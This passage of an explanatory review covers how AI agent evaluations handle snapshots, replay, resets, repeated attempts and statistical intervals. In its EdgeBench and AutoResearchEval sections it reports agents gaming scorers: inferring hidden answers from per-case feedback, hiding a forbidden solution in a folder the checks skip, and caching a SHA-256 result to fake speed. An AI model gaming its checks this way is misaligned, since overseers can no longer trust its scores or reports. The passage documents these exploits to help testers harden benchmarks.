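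A snapshot lets the tester return to any moment saved in advance. Between two of the agent's actions, the harness copies the files, the memory of all running programs and their open connections. To restore that moment, it stops whatever is running, puts the copies back and continues. For this to work, the tester has to find and copy everything that affects what happens next. Coding agents usually work in containers, which keep a program and its files separate from the rest of the machine. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that two well-known coding harnesses stop, save and relaunch the container, which discards whatever was in memory.

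Complete snapshots take time and space. *DeltaBox* (2026) hides the delay by copying while the agent waits for the model's next response. It can also skip the snapshot after a read-only step and repeat the step later if someone wants to return to that point.

A snapshot can't include a service that belongs to someone else. Guo and colleagues work around this by recording how to undo each remote change, for instance by keeping the old values of database rows that the agent overwrites. Their method depends on the service offering some way to undo the change.

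The third method is replay. The tester starts from a clean environment and repeats the actions logged in an earlier run, in order, up to a chosen point, comparing each result with the recorded one. A live agent can then take over. Replay can reach a moment that nobody saved, but it needs a complete log, the right starting state, and actions that have the same effects the second time. It also repeats effects outside the test environment, so if an order for bread sends a real email, replaying the order sends another.

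*Chronicle* (2026) describes a variant that returns the recorded results of model and tool calls instead of executing them again, so the replay doesn't send a second email. However, it checks that the replay is following the original only by counting the calls of each kind, so it misses a change in their order. It also misses any call with a random result that the developer forgot to mark for recording, because that call runs live.

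Some systems verify a restored state before using it. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), a report on training a model for office tasks, describes one that accepts the state only if its fingerprints match. A fingerprint is a short code computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data change.

### Same snapshot, different future

A restored run can have matching fingerprints and still continue differently from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program took the agent's place, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved the same as one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when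 the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%.

The snapshots did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, which the seed fixes in advance. By the time Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the original run had already used some of the numbers, but each copy started again from the beginning of the sequence. The copies therefore drew the same numbers as one another, but different ones from the original. Saving the position as well removed every difference.

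The fault in these snapshots appears only when a tester compares a restored run with the original run's continuation. Loading a snapshot twice would not have revealed it, and neither would comparing scores, because the final grades were the same in every case. It is still unclear how much the fault matters in practice, since the experiment had no language model to react to the different tool failures.

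Many tests don't need an identical future. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original one. In the shop, different customers could arrive after the reset, as long as the chances of each kind of customer were the same. This is enough for comparing averages over many runs, though five copies with the same random numbers give only one sample of the environment's randomness. A tester may need the identical future to find out why one particular run failed.

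### How many of 71 runs came back

Whether a replay has reproduced a run also depends on what the tester compares. Liu and Lu (2026) studied this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for tasks such as messaging, music and payments. They replayed all 71 failed runs from an old set of 147 in which GPT-4o had operated the apps by writing code. They executed the recorded code unchanged, without calling a model.

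They first tried to reproduce the original runs using the declared settings, including the seed. They then tried again, also resetting the random-number generator before every interaction. A run counted as reproduced only if two fresh attempts matched the original in printed text, database changes, and the verdict and test counts from AppWorld's own checks. The declared settings reproduced 42 runs, and the extra resets raised the number to 68. The table shows the results under looser definitions.

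| What has to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Text, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The one run missing from the last row never finished within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

Most of the gap of 26 came from differences in printed text. In 25 of the runs, the replay with the declared settings first differed from the original in text about the expiry of a login token, a code that proves a user has logged in. When Liu and Lu ignored printed text, the gap shrank to four. In those four runs, the databases themselves differed, for example in password-reset codes, but the verdict was the same.

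The declared settings therefore reproduced 42, 66 or 70 runs, depending on what "the same run" means. Matching verdicts are enough to confirm how many runs failed. Finding the cause of a failure will probably require matching databases too. If a live agent will continue from the restored state, the text also matters, because the agent reads it and may react to a different expiry time.

Even a replay that matches in all these respects may lack something a later action needs. One of the 71 runs contained 20 logins, and both kinds of replay passed every check. Each login produced a different token in the replay with the declared settings, but all 20 tokens were identical in the replay with the extra resets. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. The change succeeded after the replay with the declared settings.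 After the replay with the extra resets, the app rejected the change because logging out had also cancelled the first token.

Liu and Lu wrote that program to expose the difference, and their study covers only one old version of AppWorld, one harness, and recorded code that could not adapt to what the environment returned. They found no mismatches when they replayed twelve hand-picked runs from a second benchmark. The gap of 26 is good evidence that the definition matters, but it can't be used to estimate how often replays fail elsewhere.

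### Scenes that depend on earlier runs

Rebuilding from a seed can also go wrong. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 22 bugs, including several that affect resets, across seven benchmarks in which simulated robots handle objects. They examined the benchmarks after noticing that sped-up versions of a model, which only approximate its computations, sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

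In the RoboTwin benchmark, the same seed could produce different clutter on the table depending on how many runs the program had already carried out. If the program crashes after 30 runs and the tester restarts it, run 31 may have a different scene than it would have had without the crash. In the RoboCasa benchmark, a tester could save the end of a successful run, load it again and have it judged a failure. Loading restored the robot and the objects to their places, but the program that judges success still used target positions from a different scene.

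Such faults can change which model looks best. In LIBERO-PRO, a third benchmark, some new scenes loaded old object positions, so objects began in mid-air, fell and bounced off the table. In another task, the robot's instruction was to turn the stove on, but the scoring program required it to be off. Fixing the benchmark's bugs raised the original model's success rate on one task by 52.8 percentage points and moved it from last place to first.

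Designers can test a benchmark for reset faults before anyone uses it. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents a simulated computer network with attackers and defenders. Each reset uses the seed to reinitialize every part of the simulator that keeps state. Log entries take their times from a seeded starting date, never from the computer's clock. An automatic test replays a reference run and compares its fingerprint with a stored one. A second test takes a fingerprint of everything the agents can observe, and alternates between two environments in one program to check that neither affects the other. New code must pass these tests, though they check only that the simulator repeats itself, not that it is realistic.

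### Several agents at one difficult moment

Once a tester can restore a state reliably, they can start several runs from the same difficult moment. In the earlier shop example, eight of 20 runs got stuck in the mailbox and never reached the choice between the two bakeries. If the tester saves the shop's state just after the approved bakery reports a delay and starts each run there, all 20 reach the choice without repeating the earlier steps. Different agents also face the same stock, message and deadline, so none of them starts in an easier situation.

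*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) branched runs in which agents repaired software. One model first worked on a task to the end. For each branch, Gonuguntla started a fresh container and repeated that model's commands up to 30% or 70% of the way through the run. The same model or a different one then received the message history and continued. The replay rebuilt 707 of 708 branches exactly, judging by return codes, but these show only whether each command succeeded, so matching them is a much looser check than comparing databases.

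The branches in which the same model continued serve as a control. When a small model took over from a larger one at the 30% point, its first action differed from the original in 76.7% of branches. When the larger model continued its own work, the figure was 5.6%, so the switch accounted for most of the difference. But when the small model continued its own work, its first action differed in 35.2% of branches, even though Gonuguntla had set both models to always choose the most likely next token. Restoring the environment exactly therefore does not guarantee that an agent will repeat its actions, and without the control, a tester could mistake this variation for an effect of the new model. The experiment is less informative about success, because the models working alone solved at most 3% of the tasks.

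Branching has a disadvantage when an agent inherits a history it didn't make. Gonuguntla notes that the new model picks up some of the first model's style from the message history. It may also treat old mistakes differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same false claims either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims were attributed to one of those other sources. An agent that inherits a bad bread order may therefore notice the problem sooner than the agent that placed it.

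The second agent might also never have reached the saved moment on its own. If the first agent has spent nearly all the shop's money on tea, the test measures how well the second can rescue a shop full of tea, which may matter little if the second agent would never have bought so much. A fairer design would save difficult moments from both agents' runs and have both agents continue from all of them. This would show whether each agent does better with its own history or with the other's.

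This is less of a problem when the same agent continues in every branch and the tester changes something else. In one experiment, *AgentRewind* (2026) starts two branches from identical copies of a failed state, including the agent's context and files. Both branches receive the same account of the failure, but the agent can go back to an earlier point in only one of them. A consistent difference in results is therefore probably due to that option.

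### Damage that a reset hides

Resets between tasks remove the consequences of an agent's earlier work. *ChainSWE* (2026) has coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. In one mode, the harness resets the code before each bug and applies the correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, the agent's own changes stay in the code. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report success rates per bug of 58.9% with resets and 36.5% without. A company that leaves an agent in charge of its software for months should expect a success rate closer to the second figure, unless people correct the agent's mistakes.

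Faulty code can usually be repaired, but some actions are irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studies such actions using simulated robots that learn by trial and error. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how easily the robot can get into a situation it can't escape. In one task, a robot arm pushes an object across a table towards a goal. A higher setting puts the goal closer to the edge, and the arm can't retrieve an object that falls to the floor.

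A program called the reset oracle labels which states are beyond recovery. It saves the simulator's state, searches for a way back to the start, and then restores the saved state. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no way back, so the oracle may label too many states as irreversible, though Shaik and Venkataraman call the labels conservative.

As the goal moved towards the edge of the table, the share of test runs that ended beyond recovery rose from 10% to 95% for robots that had learned without resets, but stayed at zero for robots that had learned with them. To check whether the narrower margin had simply made the task harder, Shaik and Venkataraman built a second version with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended beyond recovery.

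Small risks of an irreversible mistake add up over time, just as the risk of failure does in a long task, and frequent resets hide this. Suppose an agent in the shop has a 1% chance of deleting the customer records each day. It would pass 99% of one-day tests, but in a shop without backups it would have a 63% chance of losing the records within 100 days.

The risk can fall if an agent learns to avoid the danger. In a navigation task, one method that planned ahead eventually found a way to cross a trap at high speed without getting caught. But it got stuck while learning, which is acceptable only in a simulator. These robots are also very different from language models, so the results illustrate the problem but don't show how often office agents make irreversible mistakes. Testers can measure this by counting such mistakes in each run before they reset the environment.

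Live tasks can't be reset this way. After the App Store experiment, a tester could have restored the virtual Mac, but Apple would still have had a record of the account and the app. A second attempt with a new account and a different app would be similar but not identical. Undoing an action may also leave traces. A refund returns a customer's money but doesn't make the customer forget a spoiled order. Testers who repeat a live task should therefore record the date, the accounts and any earlier contact with the people involved, and treat the second run as a new case.

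## How repeated attempts change what a score means

An exact reset makes runs comparable, but it also lets a program repeat a success without being able to do the task. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* with what they call a replay agent. For each task in a benchmark, they recorded the clicks, taps and keystrokes of a successful run by a leading model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated those actions in order, without taking any input from the screen.

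| Benchmark | Starting state of a task | Leading model | Replay agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | Always the same | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | Always the same | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone apps) | Varies | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The leading model was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld. The script did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld. The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of its 201 tasks, because the others needed outside services, ran unreliably or contained a fault. On DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built, the script succeeded only at simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

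D'Oro and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that benchmarks with fixed starts largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. Opus 4.6 had to find each sequence before anyone could record it, so its 70.6% may well reflect real skill. But the score alone isn't enough to establish that, because replaying the recorded actions could produce the same score, and so could a less skilled model whose training data included successful runs.

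### Why a recording matches pass@k

Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and the tester gives it k independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Otherwise at least one succeeds, and the tester records it. If the environment is deterministic, the same actions from the same start always have the same result, so the recording is certain to work again. If every attempt failed, there is nothing to replay. For each task, then:

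chance that the replay succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The replay agent's expected score, averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark, therefore equals the pass@k of the agent it copied.

An agent with a 30% success rate fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. Its pass@10 is therefore about 97%, and a script that replays the best of its ten attempts has the same expected score. Two attempts give 51%, and five give 83%. As the number of attempts grows, the script's expected score approaches 100% on any benchmark of this kind, provided the agent has some chance of success at every task.

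The 97% figure is also correct only if the agent has a 30% chance of solving each task. An agent that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also averages 30%, but its pass@10 is 30%. If it always solves two tasks, solves two more half the time and never solves the remaining six, its average is still 30% but its pass@10 is about 40%. A reader therefore can't work out pass@k from the average score alone and needs the success rate on each task.

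The script may have beaten Opus 4.6 by only half a point on OSWorld partly because the model usually got the same result each time it tried a task, or because D'Oro and colleagues recorded very few attempts. They also mention small mismatches caused by unreliable behaviour in the benchmarks, so some recordings may have failed on replay. If recordings worked only nine times in ten, the script's expected score in the 30% example would fall from 97% to about 87% (0.9 × 97%).

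### When one success in ten is enough

Researchers designed pass@k to evaluate models that write programs. The tester can generate ten candidates, run each in isolation so that failures do no damage, and keep one that passes the tests. Formal mathematics is similar, because a proof checker can reject nine faulty proofs and accept the tenth.

In the invented shop, pass@10 would be a reasonable measure of an agent whose draft orders are checked by a script before anyone sends them, but a poor measure of an agent that sends the orders itself, because nine wrong deliveries may arrive along with the right one. An owner who needs every order to be right would want pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

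Someone also has to be able to recognise a successful attempt. Ten drafts from an agent with a 30% success rate will include at least one good draft about 97% of the time, but an owner who picks one at random has only a 30% chance of getting a good one. Even with a perfect check, the owner needs 3.3 attempts on average to get the first success.

D'Oro and colleagues call pass@k fundamentally inappropriate for agents that operate a computer, because each run changes the state of the applications. They are right about an agent that will work on a live system, but an attacker with a resettable copy can practise on it until something works, then repeat the same actions on the original. If the two systems behave identically, pass@k is a good estimate of the attacker's chance of success. A tester who wants to know whether an agent could ever do something harmful therefore has good reason to report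 pass@k, along with the number of attempts and their cost.

Taking the best attempt can also make models look more alike. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times each on the 36 long engineering and research tasks in their AutoResearchEval. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the strongest and weakest model was 0.237 when they averaged the three runs and 0.122 when they took the best. On GPU programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the higher average (0.617 against 0.493 for GPT-5.5), but GPT-5.5 had the higher best-of-three score (0.722 against 0.702). A company that can run such a task three times and check the results might therefore choose GPT-5.5, though Opus 4.7 is probably the better choice for a single run.

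### Attempts that reveal the answers

Repeated attempts give an agent more chances to score well, and if the tester returns a score each time, the agent also learns about the test. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. They can repeatedly submit their work to a judge program, which runs hidden tests in a separate container and returns feedback. While building the benchmark, the researchers searched the logs for agents that had raised their scores without using the ability the task was meant to test.

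In a fluid-dynamics task, agents had to predict the flow behind a cylinder. For each case, the judge returned the absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and the hidden answer. Suppose a hidden answer is 13. A guess of 10 gives an error of 3, so the answer must be 7 or 13. A second guess of 11 gives an error of 2, which leaves only 13. One agent reconstructed the hidden answers with this kind of reasoning over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of those answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165.

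Other agents took advantage of chance. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed because it recognised that more variable results raised its chance of one very good evaluation. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its mean was 484. In a task to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, the judge at first tested every controller on the same single episode. One agent's controller earned 301.5 points on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes in a local test.

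Hiding the test cases doesn't prevent every shortcut. In a programming task, an agent found that the checks for cheating skipped one folder, so it moved a forbidden solution there. It solved 82 of the 84 hidden test cases and scored 0.980, against 0.121 for the best submission that followed the intended method. The Seed researchers revised or excluded the affected tasks, so examples like this don't show how often agents cheat in the finished benchmark.

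They also reduced or combined feedback that could reveal answers, limited the number of submissions and required a wait between them. For tasks with random results, the judge now uses several hidden seeds. The checks for cheating cover all the folders an agent can write to, and agents have no internet access on tasks whose answers are public.

These measures have drawbacks. More seeds require more computing, and an evaluation without internet access can't measure how well an agent does research online. Less detailed feedback also makes honest work harder. In another EdgeBench task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce a published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. The judge scored parts of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of the speed and separation of the source objects were the weakest part. It concentrated on them and raised that part's score from 64.2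 to 89.0 within about an hour. The agent would have found the problem much harder to identify from a total score alone.

Limiting submissions has a similar drawback. The agent in the gravitational-wave task made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 percentage points. A limit of 50 would have restricted cheating but might have stopped this agent before its main improvements. The task already had a two-minute wait between submissions, which allows at most 360 in 12 hours. That is fewer than the 400 used in the fluid-dynamics task, but an agent that receives a separate error for every case may need far fewer to cheat. Withholding the separate errors is therefore better protection than the wait.

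### Practice that helps on new tasks

An agent that has learned something general should also do better on tasks it hasn't practised. Pan and colleagues tested this in RealtimeBench, using instructions that GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as a teacher, wrote for Jev. They divided each game's tasks into three sets of ten, each with a different purpose.

Jev first played the ten feedback tasks at full speed. GPT-6.1 Sol studied the recordings, returned to saved moments and tried other moves with the game paused or slowed down. It then drafted instructions, had Jev try them on the feedback tasks and revised them. In Snake, for example, it told Jev to check the turn after the next one and keep an escape route open.

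Once the new instructions were final, Jev played the ten validation tasks with them. Pan and colleagues adopted them only if Jev's average was strictly higher than with the old ones. They went through this process twice. They used the ten test tasks only to measure the result, not to write or choose the instructions.

| Game | Validation score, before and after | Test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
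| Mario | 31.19 to 32.49 | 21.78 to 25.02 |
| Snake | 16.59 to 27.18 | 14.98 to 26.59 |
| Tetris | 16.54 to 24.96 | 17.73 to 27.77 |
| Temple | 3.65 to 47.04 | 10.86 to 24.90 |
| River | 20.35 to 27.74 | 8.63 to 24.87 |
| Bird | 10.00 to 19.20 | 7.07 to 16.00 |
| Mean | 16.38 to 29.77 | 13.51 to 24.19 |

The gain in Temple shows why a separate test set is necessary. Jev's score rose by 43 points on the validation tasks but by only 14 on the test tasks. Pan and colleagues had kept these instructions because they did well on the ten validation tasks, so part of the larger gain may have come from luck or a good fit with those tasks. Over all six games, the gain was 13.4 points on the validation tasks and 10.7 on the test tasks.

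Practice seems to have mattered more than reading about past failures. After one round, instructions that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote from the recordings alone gave Jev a test average of 13.08, slightly below the original 13.51. Adding only the teacher's practice raised the average to 14.14, adding only Jev's left it at 13.07, and adding both raised it to 19.35. But the versions had different amounts of practice, so some of the difference may reflect more time spent.

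The same instructions helped three models that had not taken part. StartLux 4B improved most, from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of its gain came from Temple. The test tasks came from the same six types of game as the practice tasks, so Pan and colleagues' results don't show that the instructions would help in an unfamiliar game. The method also requires states that a teacher can save and revisit, which a business dealing with real customers doesn't have.

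### What memory adds

When an agent keeps its memory during a long run, its best score can rise because it learns or because it has more chances to get lucky. The Seed researchers tried to separate these explanations on 17 EdgeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without interruption or made six two-hour attempts, with the researchers erasing everything after each one. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

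The 6.9-point difference is evidence that the agent benefited from more than extra attempts. But the agent in the continuous run also kept its files, so it could improve an existing solution instead of rebuilding one every two hours. Some tasks may also take more than two hours, so a longer run could help even an agent that learns nothing.

To control for this, Li and colleagues stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways from the same partial solution. They let the agent keep everything in one continuation, and in the other they restarted it and erased its conversation, notes and code comments. They then compared the next version of the solution that the agent saved in each continuation.

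On the 32 tasks that allowed a comparison, six of the seven models scored higher on average when they kept their memory than when they were restarted without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.013 lower on average with memory, although memory helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. The restarted agents also had to make sense of code without comments, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the code instead of lessons from past attempts.

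Individual runs show how memory can both help and mislead an agent. In a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one method scored badly, but a copy restarted without that memory went straight back to it. In a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and given it up. The agent that kept its memory stayed with the weaker algorithm, while the restarted copy implemented the stronger one correctly and overtook it.

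Li and colleagues also tested whether experience carries over to other tasks. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from one completed task and received it before attempting others of the same general kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose by 0.093 on average over 19 new tasks. Its lessons were mainly about checking constraints and undoing harmful changes, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 of 57 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell by 0.017. Claude Opus 4.7's average score hardly changed, but in one task it spent six rounds storing results for reuse although most of the inputs appeared only once.

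Gemini also carried over a trick for beating the scorer, which it had recommended in one of its lessons under the name "semantic mocking". In a task that required a faster program for computing SHA-256, a standard type of digital fingerprint, its program computed the fingerprint during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed run. Gemini's best score rose by 0.620, but its program computed fingerprints no faster than before. A higher score on a new task is therefore good evidence of learning only if the new scorer doesn't share a weakness with the old one.

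How an agent stores its experience also affects its results. For the three models that Li and colleagues compared, short lessons produced an average gain of 0.035, while access to all the files from the earlier task produced an average loss of 0.007. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that in text games with unfamiliar rules, complete records of actions and feedback can work better than summaries. The findings need not conflict, because a full record of the same game contains details that a summary may omit, while old files from a different task may be mostly irrelevant.

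### Fixed, varied and hidden starts

A fixed start gives every agent the same conditions, so a tester can compare them precisely. Suppose agent A earns $9,000 in a simulated year with a hot summer and $4,000 in one with a wet summer, while agent B earns $8,000 and $3,000. A earns $1,000 more than B in either year, but if A is tested on the wet year and B on the hot one, B appears to be $4,000 better.

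The drawback of reusing one seed is that agents and their developers can learn that particular year. In CEO-Bench, where every run used seed 42, an agent with notes from an earlier run would know which customer groups were coming and could prepare for them. Its score would then partly measure what it knew about seed 42.

DigiWorld prevents this by varying how each task starts. Each of its 387 task templates can use different details, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. Each of the 15 apps has about ten sets of stored data, ten visual designs and ten opening screens. This gives more than 3.2 million combinations, or over 8,000 per template. D'Oro and colleagues also run automatic checks on every combination, because random choices can produce an account with too little money for a transfer, or a task that is already complete.

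Evaluators can sample instead of running all 3.2 million. Drawing 20 runs at random per template gives 7,740 runs per model, which take a few hours when spread across many machines. That is still far more than the 369 runs needed to attempt each of OSWorld's fixed tasks once, and the result depends partly on which runs are drawn.

D'Oro and colleagues also compared pairs of starts that differ in only one respect. When only the visual design changed, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points. That difference is partly due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs at a task with a true success rate of 50% would differ by about 13 points on average by chance alone. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a single visual design.

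Hidden matched seeds allow exact comparison and give some protection against memorisation. The tester draws perhaps 20 starts at random, checks that the task is possible from each, keeps them secret and gives the same 20 to every agent. Agents A and B would then face the same hot and wet summers, but neither could study them beforehand. The match would be closest in a simulator like CEO-Bench's, where an agent's early decisions change fewer of the later random draws. Replaying a recording from a public practice year would probably fail, and the walking robot that had adapted to a single episode would score badly.

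This arrangement would not have stopped every exploit. The agent in the fluid-dynamics task worked out hidden answers from detailed feedback, and it could do the same with 20 hidden starts. To prevent this, the tester has to return only a total, or no score until the test is over. *EdgeBench* scores an agent's work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results. Gemini's stored fingerprint would also still work after a change of seed, because it exploited a weakness in how the test measured time.

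Hidden seeds also become less reliable with repeated attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of five points. The best of the 20 will score about nine points above their true average, even though nobody has seen the seeds. The tester can reduce this effect by allowing only a few official attempts, or by choosing the best version on one hidden set and measuring it on another, as Pan and colleagues did with their validation and test tasks.

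Keeping the seeds secret also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. A sensible compromise is to publish the seeds after each round and draw new ones for the next. The tester can run one unchanged agent on both sets to check whether the new set is harder. Pan and colleagues released their task definitions and replay logs, so developers could now train on the test tasks, and high scores by later models will be less convincing.

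### What to disclose about earlier attempts

A score of 90% could come from an agent's first attempt or from the best of fifty. Testers should therefore report the number of earlier attempts on the same tasks, including those made during development, and explain how they chose which result to publish. The NetHack agent's best score, for example, would mislead readers who didn't also see its mean and the number of submissions. Testers should also report how many runs they discarded because of technical faults, and why.

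Readers also need to know what feedback the agent or its developer received. "The agent could submit its work" may mean that the agent learned only whether it had passed, or that it received an error for each of several hundred hidden cases. The report should give both the submission limit and the number of submissions the agent made.

The third item is what the agent kept from earlier attempts, including notes, saved files, written instructions and any changes to the model itself. It also matters who produced them. Jev's score of 24.19, for example, depends on instructions from a slower model and on two rounds of practice and selection, which cost $24.39 in model fees. Jev's original score of 13.51 is the better guide for someone who plans to use the model without such preparation.

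Testers should ideally publish scores with and without memory side by side. In AutoResearchEval, lessons from earlier tasks lifted DeepSeek V4 Pro's best-of-three score above LongCat-2.0's, so which model ranked higher depended on whether they received their lessons. A company that will let its agent keep notes for months may reasonably prefer the score with memory, provided the notes used in the test came from tasks like its own.

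A developer may not know whether a model was trained on the tasks, because nobody has read all the training data. But the developer can still state when the tasks and any successful runs became public and when it collected the data. If the tasks were public before the data was collected, testing the model from new starting states would give some idea of how much its performance depends on the original ones.

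## How many runs a conclusion needs

A tester can disclose every earlier attempt and still have too few runs to support a conclusion. The number needed depends on whether the tester wants to find out if the agent can do a task at all, estimate how often it succeeds, or determine whether it is better than another agent.

The one main run of the App Store experiment showed that the agent could publish an app. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time could both have produced this result, so the run gives only a vague idea of the success rate. It gives no reason to prefer this agent to an untested one. A failure would have been even less informative, since good agents also fail sometimes.

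### A range for the success rate

A confidence interval turns a count of successes into a range of plausible success rates. If testers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For runs that end in success or failure, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. It includes every rate p that lies close enough to the observed share of successes, s, in n runs:

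|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the observed share if the true rate is p. When every run succeeds, s is 1, and the condition simplifies to p ≥ n / (n + 3.84). One success in one run is therefore compatible with any rate from 1/4.84, or 21%, up to 100%. Three successes in three runs raise the lower limit to 3/6.84, or 44%. For other results, solving for p gives:

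centre = (s + 1.92/n) / (1 + 3.84/n)

distance to each limit = 1.96 / (1 + 3.84/n) × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |

The more familiar Wald interval uses the observed share inside the square root instead of p. After three successes in three runs, it gives 100% with no margin of error, which is absurd. In a simulation that D'Oro and colleagues based on their DigiWorld results, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time with three runs, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

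The Wilson limits are still approximate when there are very few runs. An agent with a 10% success rate will succeed on its first attempt one time in ten, so 21% is not a firm minimum. The stricter Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower limit of 2.5% after a single success.

Ten failures in ten runs don't prove that an agent can't do a task, because its success rate could be as high as 28%. Getting the upper limit below 5% takes 73 failures in a row. This matters most for dangerous tasks, where the tester wants to rule out success.

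### Six of ten against three of ten

One of the invented agents in the 32-step network simulation finished three of its ten runs. Suppose another agent finishes six of ten. Their intervals, 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, overlap, and a shared success rate of 45%, for example, could explain both results. If the agents were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, one agent would finish at least three more runs than the other 37% of the time.

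One agent may still be better than the other despite the overlap. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the same Wilson limits, extends from 12 points in favour of the first agent to 60 points in favour of the second. The second agent is more likely to be better, but ten runs each are too few to establish that.

Two intervals can also overlap when the evidence for a difference is fairly good. If one agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and another in 45 of 100, their separate intervals are 50% to 69% and 36% to 55%. But the interval for the difference is about 1 to 28 percentage points, which excludes zero. Testers comparing agents should therefore calculate the interval for the difference rather than rely on whether the separate intervals overlap.

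Small differences take far more runs to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 30%, a tester needs about 40 runs per agent. To have the same chance when the rates are 60% and 55%, the tester needs about 1,500 runs per agent.

### Variation from the agent and from the world

These calculations assume independent runs of one task. Results vary partly because the model's output involves some randomness, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation, and partly because situations differ. D'Oro and colleagues relate the first source of variation to how reliably the agent solves one particular problem, and the second to how well it copes across problems.

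Suppose an agent makes a profit in five of ten simulated years in the shop. If it makes a profit in all five years with a hot summer and in none of the five with a wet one, the outcome depends on the weather. If it makes a profit in about half of each kind of year, the outcome probably depends on its own choices. The average is 50% in both cases, so the tester can only tell them apart by running each kind of year several times.

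Every CEO-Bench run used seed 42, so all the runs took place in the same market. Thirty more runs with that seed would give a better estimate of how a model does in that market, but no information about how it does in any other.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, always solves five and never solves the others. It has 50 successes in 100 runs. If the tester treats these as 100 independent trials, the interval is 40% to 60%. But the repeats added no information, since every run of a task had the same result as the first. The tester has ten observations, five of them successes, and the interval for five of ten is 24% to 76%.

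Different tasks may also be related. If six tasks in the shop all require the same order form, an agent that can't operate the form fails all six for the same reason.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a score might have varied by drawing new samples from the results already collected. D'Oro and colleagues use a version that follows the structure of DigiWorld, in which apps contain scenarios, each scenario has several configurations of data and design, and each configuration may have several runs. The procedure is as follows:

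1. Calculate the success rate for each app and average the apps to get the overall score.
2. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as it has, at random and with replacement. One scenario may appear twice and another not at all.
3. For each drawn scenario, redraw the stored data, the visual design and any other feature that the test varies.
4. For each resulting configuration, redraw its runs in the same way.
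5. Calculate the overall score again from this new sample.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If a few scenarios have a large effect on the score, a bootstrap that redraws scenarios will give a wide interval, because the score changes depending on whether those scenarios are drawn. A bootstrap that redraws only the runs keeps the same scenarios every time, so its interval leaves out this variation.

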